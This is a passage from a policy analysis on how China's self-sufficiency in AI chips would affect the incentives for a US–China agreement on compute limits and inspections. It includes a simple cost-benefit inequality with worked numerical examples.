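A self-sufficient China would have less reason to sign an agreement on compute, because the United States could no longer offer chips in return for inspections or threaten to withhold them after a violation. Inspectors would also have to track two supply chains instead of one, including plants whose records the Chinese government could falsify. Uranium safeguards survived the end of the American monopoly only because the new suppliers chose to impose them on their buyers, whereas China would have to choose to impose limits on itself.

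On the other hand, dependence gives Beijing a good reason to refuse. A list of its data centres would show Washington where a cut-off would hurt most, and an accusation of cheating could become the excuse for one. With its own chips, China could open its sites without that risk. It would also have something to demand in return, namely access to American sites. The two-bloc version of flexHEG even requires each side to be able to make a trusted processor. (That may not take a complete domestic stack, since a guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip.)

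Let *B* be what China gains from limits on both countries, *C* what inspections and limits cost it, *X* the value of the foreign supply it would get for signing, and *F* the added risk of a cut-off that signing would bring. China signs if

B + X > C + F

Self-sufficiency reduces both *X* and *F* towards zero, so it makes agreement easier only if the fear was greater than the value of the offer. With *B* at 45, *C* at 40, *X* at 20 and *F* at 30, China refuses while it depends on foreign chips and signs once it makes its own. If *C* stays at 40 but *B* is 30, *X* is 25 and *F* is 10, those decisions are reversed. Once China has its own chips, only *B* and *C* matter, so Chinese leaders would sign only if they believed that unlimited AI development was dangerous for them too.

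Until then, China has a reason to wait, because its bargaining position will improve as its chip industry grows. The United States has a reason to trade chips for inspection rights soon, while China still needs the chips. But inspection rights that China accepted only to get chips would probably not last once it no longer needed that supply. They would be more likely to last if China had gained its own right to inspect American data centres and wanted to keep it.
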